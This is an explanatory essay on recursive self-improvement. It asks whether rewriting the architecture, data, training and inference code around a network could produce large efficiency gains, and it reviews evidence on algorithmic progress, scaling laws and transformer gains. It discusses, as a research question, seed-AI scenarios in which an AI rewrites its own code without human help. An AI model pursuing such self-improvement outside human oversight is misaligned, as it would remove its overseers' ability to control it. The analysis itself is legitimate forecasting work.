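# How much can be gained by improving the code around a neural network, and is it enough for self-improvement?

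## What is the code around a neural network, and who says improving it gains little?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets these weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps until the network does its task well. Engineers write the ordinary code around the weights, which defines the network's shape, gathers its training data, runs the training and then runs the finished network.

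AI systems now write some of the code around neural networks. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists cases in which AI agents sped up code for graphics chips and the training of a small language model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in June 2026 of "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). How far this can go depends on how much the code can still be improved. People have argued about that for years, and one side holds that little improvement is possible.

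### The older picture and the objection to it

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), a sceptical essay, describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI can design something better than itself, which can design its own improved successor, and so on. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, while older writing used it much more narrowly.

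That older picture is the seed AI, a term coined by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such a system has to understand the purpose and structure of its own program and keep its original goals through every rewrite. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can swap in the new one, which makes it a slightly better programmer for the next task. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stall or to keep accelerating, with very little in between. LessWrong's reference entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder, because nobody built them with it in mind.

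In April 2023 a sceptic on the same forum turned that remark into a general objection. Training finds a network by search rather than by an engineer's design, so the network has no separate module for a job such as memory retrieval that an AI could open and improve. Whatever does that job is spread across billions of weights. An AI that inspected its own mind, found the flaws and fixed them would therefore need a skill that nobody has, and the sceptic thought this skill would arrive well after AI had become dangerous in other ways. The sceptic granted that a network could help to train a better successor. But each successor would need its own training run, which the sceptic priced at between tens of millions and billions of dollars for the largest models, so repeated improvement of this kind would be slow.

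The second part of the objection was that the available gains are less radical than people imagine, because each further step in intelligence takes more computation than the last. This part doesn't depend on whether an AI can rewrite its own mind. The essayist Gwern answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that small advantages on single tasks can compound into large ones.

The reply went after the first leg. Weights, it said, are more like compiled code. A programmer writes source code in a readable language, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine; to change the program, the programmer edits the source and compiles again, and hardly ever touches the machine instructions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had drawn the same comparison in 2017, in *Software 2.0*, where the dataset and the network's architecture are the source and training "compiles" them into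 the finished network. The 2023 reply drew the boundary wider and counted four parts:

- the code that defines the architecture;
- the code that collects the data;
- the code that runs the training;
- the code that uses the trained network, which includes prompts, interfaces to the outside world and the way the program picks its words.

An AI that can program can work on all four without understanding a single weight. This refutes the claim that self-improvement is impossible in deep learning, but not the sceptics' second argument, which they fell back on, that there is little to gain from changing this code. Their opponents thought this highly unlikely, but neither side measured anything.

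### One model, from file to answer

The four parts are easiest to see in a system with code short enough to read. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a complete chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code, according to Willison's note of the same name (2025). A person can read the code in a weekend or two. NVIDIA's instructions for running the project put the default model at about a billion weights, which nobody can read.

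The file gpt.py defines the architecture, which is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, a step called attention, and then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The user sets only the number of layers, and the code works out the rest. According to Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), each token's list has 64 numbers per layer, so a network with 24 layers represents each token by 1,536 numbers. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise.

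The next files handle the data. One downloads a large body of text, and another splits it into tokens and sends them to the chips in batches.

The training script then feeds the network a batch, and the network predicts the next token at every position. The loss measures how poor each prediction is. If the network gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log₂ *p* bits: 1 bit if *p* was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and close to zero if it was nearly one. The script works backwards through the network to find which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss. The optimiser, which is in a separate file, sets how far each weight moves. The script then repeats the process with the next batch. A full run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Eight rented NVIDIA H100 chips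 can do this in about two hours, for about $48. By the end, the loss is around 0.72 bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one letter. Further training on conversations enables the network to answer questions, and the program saves the weights to disk.

From here on the weights stay fixed. A user types a question into a web page, and a file called engine.py loads the weights and runs the network on the question, which is called inference. The network returns probabilities for the next token. The engine draws one token from them, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. The engine keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid repeating work. Another file lets the model write a short Python program, run it and read the result. The project stores most weights as 32-bit numbers but computes with 16-bit numbers where the hardware allows.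 Using fewer bits like this is called quantisation, and it can go much further. Commercial products have far more code at this stage, including long sets of standing instructions, search tools, memory and automatic retries. Engineers call all of this together a harness.

The project keeps a public record of how long it takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with entries for changes to several of these parts. The time stood at 3.04 hours in late January 2026. A slightly deeper network, with 8-bit arithmetic in training, brought it to 2.91 hours, and larger batches brought it to 2.76. In March, switching to a different training dataset brought it to 2.02, saving more than the two earlier changes combined. This roughly fits Karpathy's argument in *Software 2.0* that architectures and training systems were becoming standard goods and that most of the active work had moved to the data. However,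 three entries on one very small model are weak evidence for ranking the parts.

### What it costs to try a change

Some code changes improve an existing network without retraining it. Someone who rewrites engine.py, the prompt, or the rule for sampling tokens can load the saved weights and see the effect within minutes, so testing a bad idea uses only a little inference and time.

A change to gpt.py doesn't improve the network already on disk, whose weights may not even fit the new shape. Someone has to train a new network to find out whether the change helps, so any benefit is a gain from retraining. In *nanochat* that is still cheap. Karpathy tries most ideas on a 12-layer network that trains in about five minutes, which costs $2 at $24 an hour for the eight chips. But this cheap test can mislead. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* reports that many ideas that work at small scale carry over to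 larger models, "but not all", and that one carefully tuned setting had a different best value at the target size. The $2 run is therefore useful for filtering ideas, but the final test is the full $48 run. If a developer's full run costs a hundred million dollars, most ideas will never get that final test.

Some of the four parts can produce both kinds of gain. A faster routine for attention speeds up inference on existing weights and makes the next training run cheaper. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on top of finished weights, counts as retraining here because it produces new weights, even though it costs a small fraction of a run from scratch. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a large one, counts as retraining for the same reason.

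This distinction matters for self-improvement because an AI system could try hundreds of changes to its own harness during one large training run. If most of the available gain comes from the harness, the price of training runs, on which much of the 2023 objection rested, matters much less. If most of it comes from architecture, data and training code, self-improvement still requires expensive training runs, and progress depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.

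### Three things "small" can mean

"There is not much to gain" sounds like one claim. People have used it for at least three.

The most literal version of the claim is about efficiency. It holds that perfecting the code might cut the computation needed for the same result by 20 per cent, or by half, but never to a hundredth. Experiments can test this if they are careful about what they count. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and by January 2026 Karpathy could beat it for $73, roughly 600 times less. But *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, so the code accounts for only part of that drop. *Foom & Doom 1* takes the opposing view and expects a far more compute-efficient kind of AI to appear suddenly. The usual evidence that better methods exist is that humans learn from far less data than language models do.

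When opponents in the 2023 exchange pressed the point, the sceptical side gave "small" a different meaning. It said that no improvement to the algorithms would change the way intelligence grows with computing power. If each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount of ability, a rewrite that makes each FLOP as useful as ten adds that amount once. The next step still takes ten times as much computation as the last. On this reading a tenfold or even thousandfold gain is "small", because it moves a developer along the curve without changing the curve's shape. The word is an odd choice, since such a gain would greatly reduce what a developer has to spend on chips to reach a given level of ability.

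The last meaning is that the gains may be real but too weak to keep self-improvement going. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post from about 2022, borrows a model from nuclear fission. In the post's version, *k* is the amount of further intelligence that one extra unit of intelligence makes it possible to produce. If *k* is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before and growth is explosive. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the process dies out. The post argues that *k* is probably below 1, because scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its computation and data, show that each equal improvement takes more of both than the last. This is only indirect evidence about code, because a scaling law describes the effect of adding computation to a fixed method, not of changing the method. The post also says that algorithmic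 self-improvement is the area where least is known. Its main observation there, that no automatically designed method was in wide use, dates from before AI systems could program well.

Evidence for one of these claims need not settle the others. Suppose a single rewrite cut the compute needed for training a hundredfold and left nothing further to find. The multiplier would be enormous, but the curve might keep its shape, and the loop would stop after one turn. If instead each rewrite gained only 10 per cent but made the next one quicker to find, the loop would continue for as long as there were more such rewrites to find.

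## What would make a gain large?

To call a rewrite a hundredfold improvement, a researcher has to compare the old and new training methods at equal quality. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function of scale. If the old method reaches a certain loss with C FLOPs and the new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss, the gain at that scale is f(C). For example, if the old method took 10²⁰ FLOPs and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimiser and the split between a bigger network and more data. The measure fails when one method stops improving before it reaches the loss being compared, since no amount of compute would then close the gap.

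Researchers often multiply the gain by the compute that a developer has, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls the product effective compute. With a constant gain of 5, a developer who uses 10²⁰ FLOPs gets the model that the old method would have produced with 5 × 10²⁰. This calculation fails for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one that has already been trained. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, which would count as a gain of more than 30. But a developer whose largest run took 10²⁵ FLOPs can use distillation only to copy the resulting model with less compute, not to produce the better model that 30 times as much compute would have given.

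### Shifted curves and steeper curves

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Everything above it is reducible loss. (These losses are per token, so they don't compare directly with *nanochat*'s 0.72 bits per byte.) On a plot of reducible loss against compute, with both axes marked in powers of ten, the curve becomes a straight line that slopes gently downwards.

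Some changes to the code shift this line to the left without tilting it. Then f is constant, and a 2× gain is 2× for a hobbyist and for the largest company. Other changes make the line steeper. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) under the old method and as C^(−b) under the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. When a and b are equal, the power of C disappears and only k is left. When b is larger, the gain grows with C.

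Both kinds occur in practice. Gundlach and colleagues undid four refinements that engineers have made to the transformer since 2017, and the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, which is close to a pure shift. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had an exponent of 0.067. With 0.067 and 0.093 in the formula, the gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer nearly doubles each time C grows tenfold. Giving a transformer ten times as much compute improves it as much as giving an LSTM about 24 times as much.

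A steeper line can also start above the old one and cross it only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a researcher could then reject a method in small tests even though it would do better than the old one in a full-sized run. Anyone, human or AI, who filters ideas with $2 experiments runs this risk.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. For example, transformers with mixture-of-experts layers pass each token through only part of the network. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. The gain over LSTMs grows even if nobody invents anything in those years, because the models are getting bigger.

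### What a tenfold gain buys

A rewrite that gives a constant 10× gain would reduce the reducible loss on the same chips by 19 per cent, since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81. Halving the reducible loss would require a gain of 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700×.

| Gain | Fall in reducible loss at the same compute | Fall in compute at the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6% | 50% |
| 10× | 19% | 90% |
| 100× | 35% | 99% |
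| 1,700× | 50% | 99.94% |

The tenfold gain can look small or large depending on the measure. It looks small when quoted as the 19 per cent, and smaller still as a change in total loss. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly the scale of these experiments, the total falls from 4.16 to 3.73, or about 10 per cent. The gain looks much larger when described as cutting the cost of a $100 million training run to $10 million. It can also be measured in time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain is worth about 20 months of growth.

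All of these figures describe the same rewrite. Cost is the most useful figure for a developer who only needs a model of a certain quality, and loss is the most useful for one who wants the best model that a fixed stock of chips can produce. An AI system that improves its own training code would benefit in both ways. Its successor would be somewhat better, and the same chips could run ten times as many experiments of the old quality.

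### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

A 19 per cent fall in loss is hard to translate into new abilities. One reader of the 2023 sceptic's draft objected that loss scores a single prediction, while any serious attempt at self-improvement would take a long series of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *q* and one failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *qⁿ*. A system with a 1 per cent error rate per step finishes a 500-step task 0.7 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 8 per cent, making success about twelve times as likely.

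That doesn't avoid the power law in this simple model, because halving the error rate only doubles the length of task that the system can finish half the time, from 69 steps to about 138. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, that doubling would need a gain of 1,700×. The model leaves out the possibility that a system notices and repairs its mistakes, which would change these numbers a good deal.

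The same reader's second point seems stronger. Loss is an average over all the text, and so little of that text requires hard thinking that the hard predictions barely affect the average. A model that had memorised some more arbitrary facts might show the same small drop in loss as one that had learned to find the key step in a proof. Ability at hard predictions may therefore improve far faster than the exponent of 0.093 suggests, or more slowly. Another reviewer largely agreed but still thought that scaling laws were strong evidence against an explosion from scale alone. The reviewer added that it was unclear how methods such as self-prompting and repeated fine-tuning would scale.

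### The argument from sublinear returns

The sceptic had a more theoretical reason to expect little from better code. On this view, intelligence is something like the ability to solve problems. The work needed to solve most problems in computer science grows faster than the size of the problem, and for most of the interesting ones it grows exponentially. These limits apply to every algorithm, including any that an AI might invent. Doubling the compute therefore less than doubles the intelligence, which is what "sublinear returns" means. Scaling laws show the same thing in neural networks, because they are power laws with small exponents. The sceptic concluded that no change to the code could yield linear returns.

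The sceptic accepted that AI could eventually become far more intelligent than people, but expected progress to be slow unless the supply of chips grew very quickly.

Some of the limits are theorems. A list of *n* items can be in *n*! different orders, and in the worst case, comparing two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders. A program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some lists. This limit applies only to sorting by comparison, so it doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers by their digits. Mathematicians have also proved that perfect chess play on boards of arbitrary size takes exponential time, but chess programs still beat every human because they need only good moves on one size of board.

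The sceptic anticipated this and replied that settling for approximate answers, or for typical cases, generally doesn't make a hard problem linear. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what usually happens, not a proof that covers all algorithms.

### When a conjectured limit falls

Many of the best-known limits are conjectures. A standard example concerns 3-SAT, which one participant in the 2023 exchange cited as likely to be exponentially hard. The input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition lists three variables with a value for each, and holds if at least one variable has its listed value. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm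 for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which has a computer-checked proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a second algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens.

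The evidence for conjectures of this kind had never been strong. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints notes from about two years earlier on why people believed a similar conjecture, that no algorithm can check whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. The main reason was that many people had tried to find such an algorithm and failed, which the notes call "not mathematical evidence". An argument that treats such limits as facts is therefore weaker than it looks, especially now that AI systems can join the search for faster algorithms.

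Even after this refutation, the sceptic's conclusion mostly holds. In the new running time, the exponent is a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Doubling the computing time still adds very few variables to the largest problem a computer can solve, so the returns remain far below linear. Fortnow also writes in his post that the algorithm gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

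OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, a search method that practical solvers use. CDCL takes exponential time in the worst case, but engineers rely on it because the formulas they meet are rarely that bad. The participant who brought up 3-SAT in 2023 had similarly argued that people are terrible at solving such problems in their heads but built computers and then special solvers, and that an AI could extend its own abilities with tools in the same way.

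Whether P equals NP is still an open question. If it does, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the input size. Most theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but even this broader claim that 3-SAT is hard is unproven.

Matrix multiplication matters more directly for neural networks, which spend most of their compute on it. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an AI-found method that takes about *n*^2.25. The proven minimum is about *n*², because the answer has *n*² entries. As with 3-SAT, the exponent describes only how the number of steps grows with *n*, and a large enough constant factor would make the new method useless for matrices of the sizes found in real networks.

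The appeal to scaling laws has a similar weakness, because a change to the code can alter the curve, as the move from LSTMs to transformers did. Returns were still far from linear after that move. With the new exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 19 per cent instead of 14. Even the power-law form may not be fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Sorscher and others that scaling can be exponential when a good enough rule selects the training data.

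One reviewer of the sceptic's draft noted that the resources an AI can win with its intelligence may matter more to it than how much intelligence it gets from its compute. In a market where the slightly better competitor takes most of the business, a small improvement in ability could pay for a lot of new hardware.

### Many constant gains in a short time

Another reply in the 2023 exchange accepted that better growth rates might be impossible but argued that this didn't settle the question. Over a short period, many constant-factor improvements together can do as much as a better exponent. The size of the gain then depends on how far an AI can push such improvements before it runs out of them.

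The changes in *nanochat*'s record cut its training time by a factor of 1.5 in about two months. Ten rounds of that size would multiply to 58×. A change of slope as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers would add the same factor only after the developer's real compute had grown about 35,000-fold, which takes more than seven years at 4.1-fold a year. If AI systems could complete ten rounds like *nanochat*'s in one year, the constant gains would be much larger than the gain from the change of slope over that period.

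Multiplying the gains is only safe if each one is measured on code that already includes the earlier ones, as in *nanochat*'s record. Gains measured separately can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues estimated the four transformer refinements one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.55×, but all four together gave only 1.33×. Ten separate gains of 1.5× that overlapped as heavily would come to about 2.5×.

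## How much more efficient has better training code made language models?

For several years, the standard estimate was that better methods halve the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality about every eight months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that compounds to a gain of about 20,000×, or between 340× and 100 million× at the ends of the interval. Even 340× is a large gain, but the whole range comes from a statistical method with serious problems.

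### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues did not retrain old models to see how much compute they needed. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's date, its number of weights *N*, its number of training tokens *D* and its loss on a standard collection of text. They started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the network gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by constant factors, and found the factors that best fit the published results. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOPs, so the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute.

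They tried about 90 versions of this formula. The one they chose predicted held-out results well, with an R² of about 0.91, but versions in which the exponents differ or change over time reached between 0.88 and 0.91. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether progress shifts the curve or makes it steeper. Later models also tended to have both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Epoch AI's summary of the work attributes between 5 and 40 per cent of the improvement to new algorithms and the rest to more compute and data.

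A deeper problem is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the estimate. Suppose a company with better methods than its rivals can release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, so it stops there. In the dataset, its model looks as good as rival models trained on far more text. The fit then gives extra data too little weight and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit instead understates progress.

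Whitfill argues that the estimated rate of progress may be too high because of the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by β, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. Dividing the whole rate by nine would shrink a ten-year gain of 20,000× to about 3×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year could be estimated as 16.5 per cent if the hidden quality of a developer's methods rose with the size of its dataset, or as 93 per cent if it fell.

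*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability varies between developers by up to 61×, while improvements shared by all developers reduced it by only 7.5× over the period the paper covers.

### Later estimates, and why their collector distrusts them

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, surveyed the later estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker produced one in 2025, and Aaron Scher produced another the same year. A third comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, which puts results from many tests on one scale of ability. All the estimates use data on existing models.

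| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The range for the 2024 paper is wider than the original because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2× to 6× a year, close to the original range.

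Ho's own guess is about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. It also covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

The main reason for this caution is a shortage of data. An estimate needs a model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its ability, and companies often keep the compute secret. Some estimates are based on only a handful of models, which gives absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Estimates also depend on the level of ability chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition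 halved every 7.7 months for models that label 60 per cent of images correctly, and every 0.7 months for models that label 88 per cent correctly. Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Ho still believes efficiency improves several-fold each year, partly because different approaches all allow for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this simple comparison, which needs little statistics, Ho estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

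But 10× a year is hard to believe over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Both are transformers, and the known differences between them seem far too small for that. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data. The other explanation is that a few changes to the network became more valuable as companies scaled up.

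### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested that explanation by training networks with and without particular improvements. Their first experiments used a transformer with only 3.6 million weights. They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), and measured how much compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

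| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step in a layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

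None of the changes to normalisation, position encoding or activations doubled efficiency. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range, position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and an activation is a simple function that each layer applies to its numbers.

The separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to an early transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the full package gave only 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Removing one part from a modern transformer similarly leaves the other parts poorly matched.

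The 7.9× figure is rough. It comes from lines fitted through many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 5.9×. Gundlach and colleagues also use estimates from other work for improvements they did not test: 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×. The 2024 estimate implies 22,000× for 2012 to 2023, which is roughly 290 times as large.

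### From LSTMs to transformers

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale, and the best candidate is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM's memory is a fixed-size list of numbers. At each token, it computes which parts of the memory to keep, overwrite and use for the next prediction. Information from a thousand tokens earlier is available only if it is still in memory after a thousand updates. A transformer can access the earlier token directly through attention. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

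Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. Within the range of the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted lines to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

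*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which allow a rough check at larger scale. On English-to-German, the smaller transformer did slightly better than the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23×. On English-to-French, the larger transformer performed about as well as a group of older networks that used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a gain of about 52×. These gains are somewhat below 77×, and the older systems were not plain LSTMs, but the results suggest that the extrapolation was not wildly wrong up to that scale.

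### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers spent their compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large network on little text or a smaller network on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a rule for balancing the two. Under this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a network about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

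In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that this rule made networks too large and gave them too little text. Network and text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much compute, each should be roughly 3.2 times as large. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after a model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Researchers later traced the earlier mistake to small test networks, an incomplete count of their weights and a badly chosen setting for the start of training.

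Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. It gives about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7× at the typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. The gain grows with the compute budget because the two rules recommend increasingly different networks. A researcher with a small budget would hardly have noticed the mistake in Kaplan's rule. The formula assumes developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but nobody knows how many did.

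### What the total consists of

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to 2023 budgets and multiplied the gains. The total was 3,360× over the LSTM, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. Because the gains multiply instead of adding, the last column of the table shows each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
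| LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

"Everything else" is mostly mixture-of-experts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, each such layer has 256 experts, of which eight are picked for each token, plus one that every token uses. This design lets a model hold many more weights without doing more arithmetic per token.

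Estimates of how much this saves in training vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure of 2× from other studies because such networks are hard to test at small sizes. Sanderson and colleagues give 7× to 11×. The 7× comes from an experiment that matched the arithmetic per token. The 11× comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with those used to train a large ordinary transformer from Meta, though they acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to nearly 12,000×.

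Their accounting leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, between 3,360× and 22,000×. Better data or untested changes might explain it, or the exponents may be slightly off. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 3,360× estimate depends on extrapolating a line by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute, which greatly magnifies small errors in its slope. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, and the estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the slope without fixing that point, the estimate ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though the line then no longer matches the losses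 they measured.

The statistical error of the fit is much smaller than 25 per cent. A more serious worry is that the LSTM may have been poorly tuned, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. For example, the standard LSTM recipe uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If other such settings exist for larger LSTMs, some of the 352× comes from poor tuning. The transformer would probably still be more efficient, but nobody has trained a well-tuned LSTM with 10²² FLOPs to find out by how much.

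The direction of the finding is more certain than its size. The gap grew within the measured range, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling remained the two largest contributors in every version of the sensitivity test. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress together could be as little as 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law. A hobbyist training small models would therefore have seen much less progress than a large company using the same published methods.

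### Progress compared with what?

Because gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress can also depend on which older model is used as the baseline. The efficiency of one mixture-of-experts series rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much worse off a developer would be with LSTMs today, and the second measures how much the methods have improved since the series began.

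Steve Byrnes, who also wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of scale. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, so a method that assumes constant gains could have shown steady progress even if the field had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing.

One commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues had made this mistake, because their data include transformers of many sizes from different years. In principle, if a 2022 transformer did no better than a 2019 transformer with the same compute, the fit should show no progress between them. In practice, as the commenter also noted, date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the fit has trouble separating their effects.

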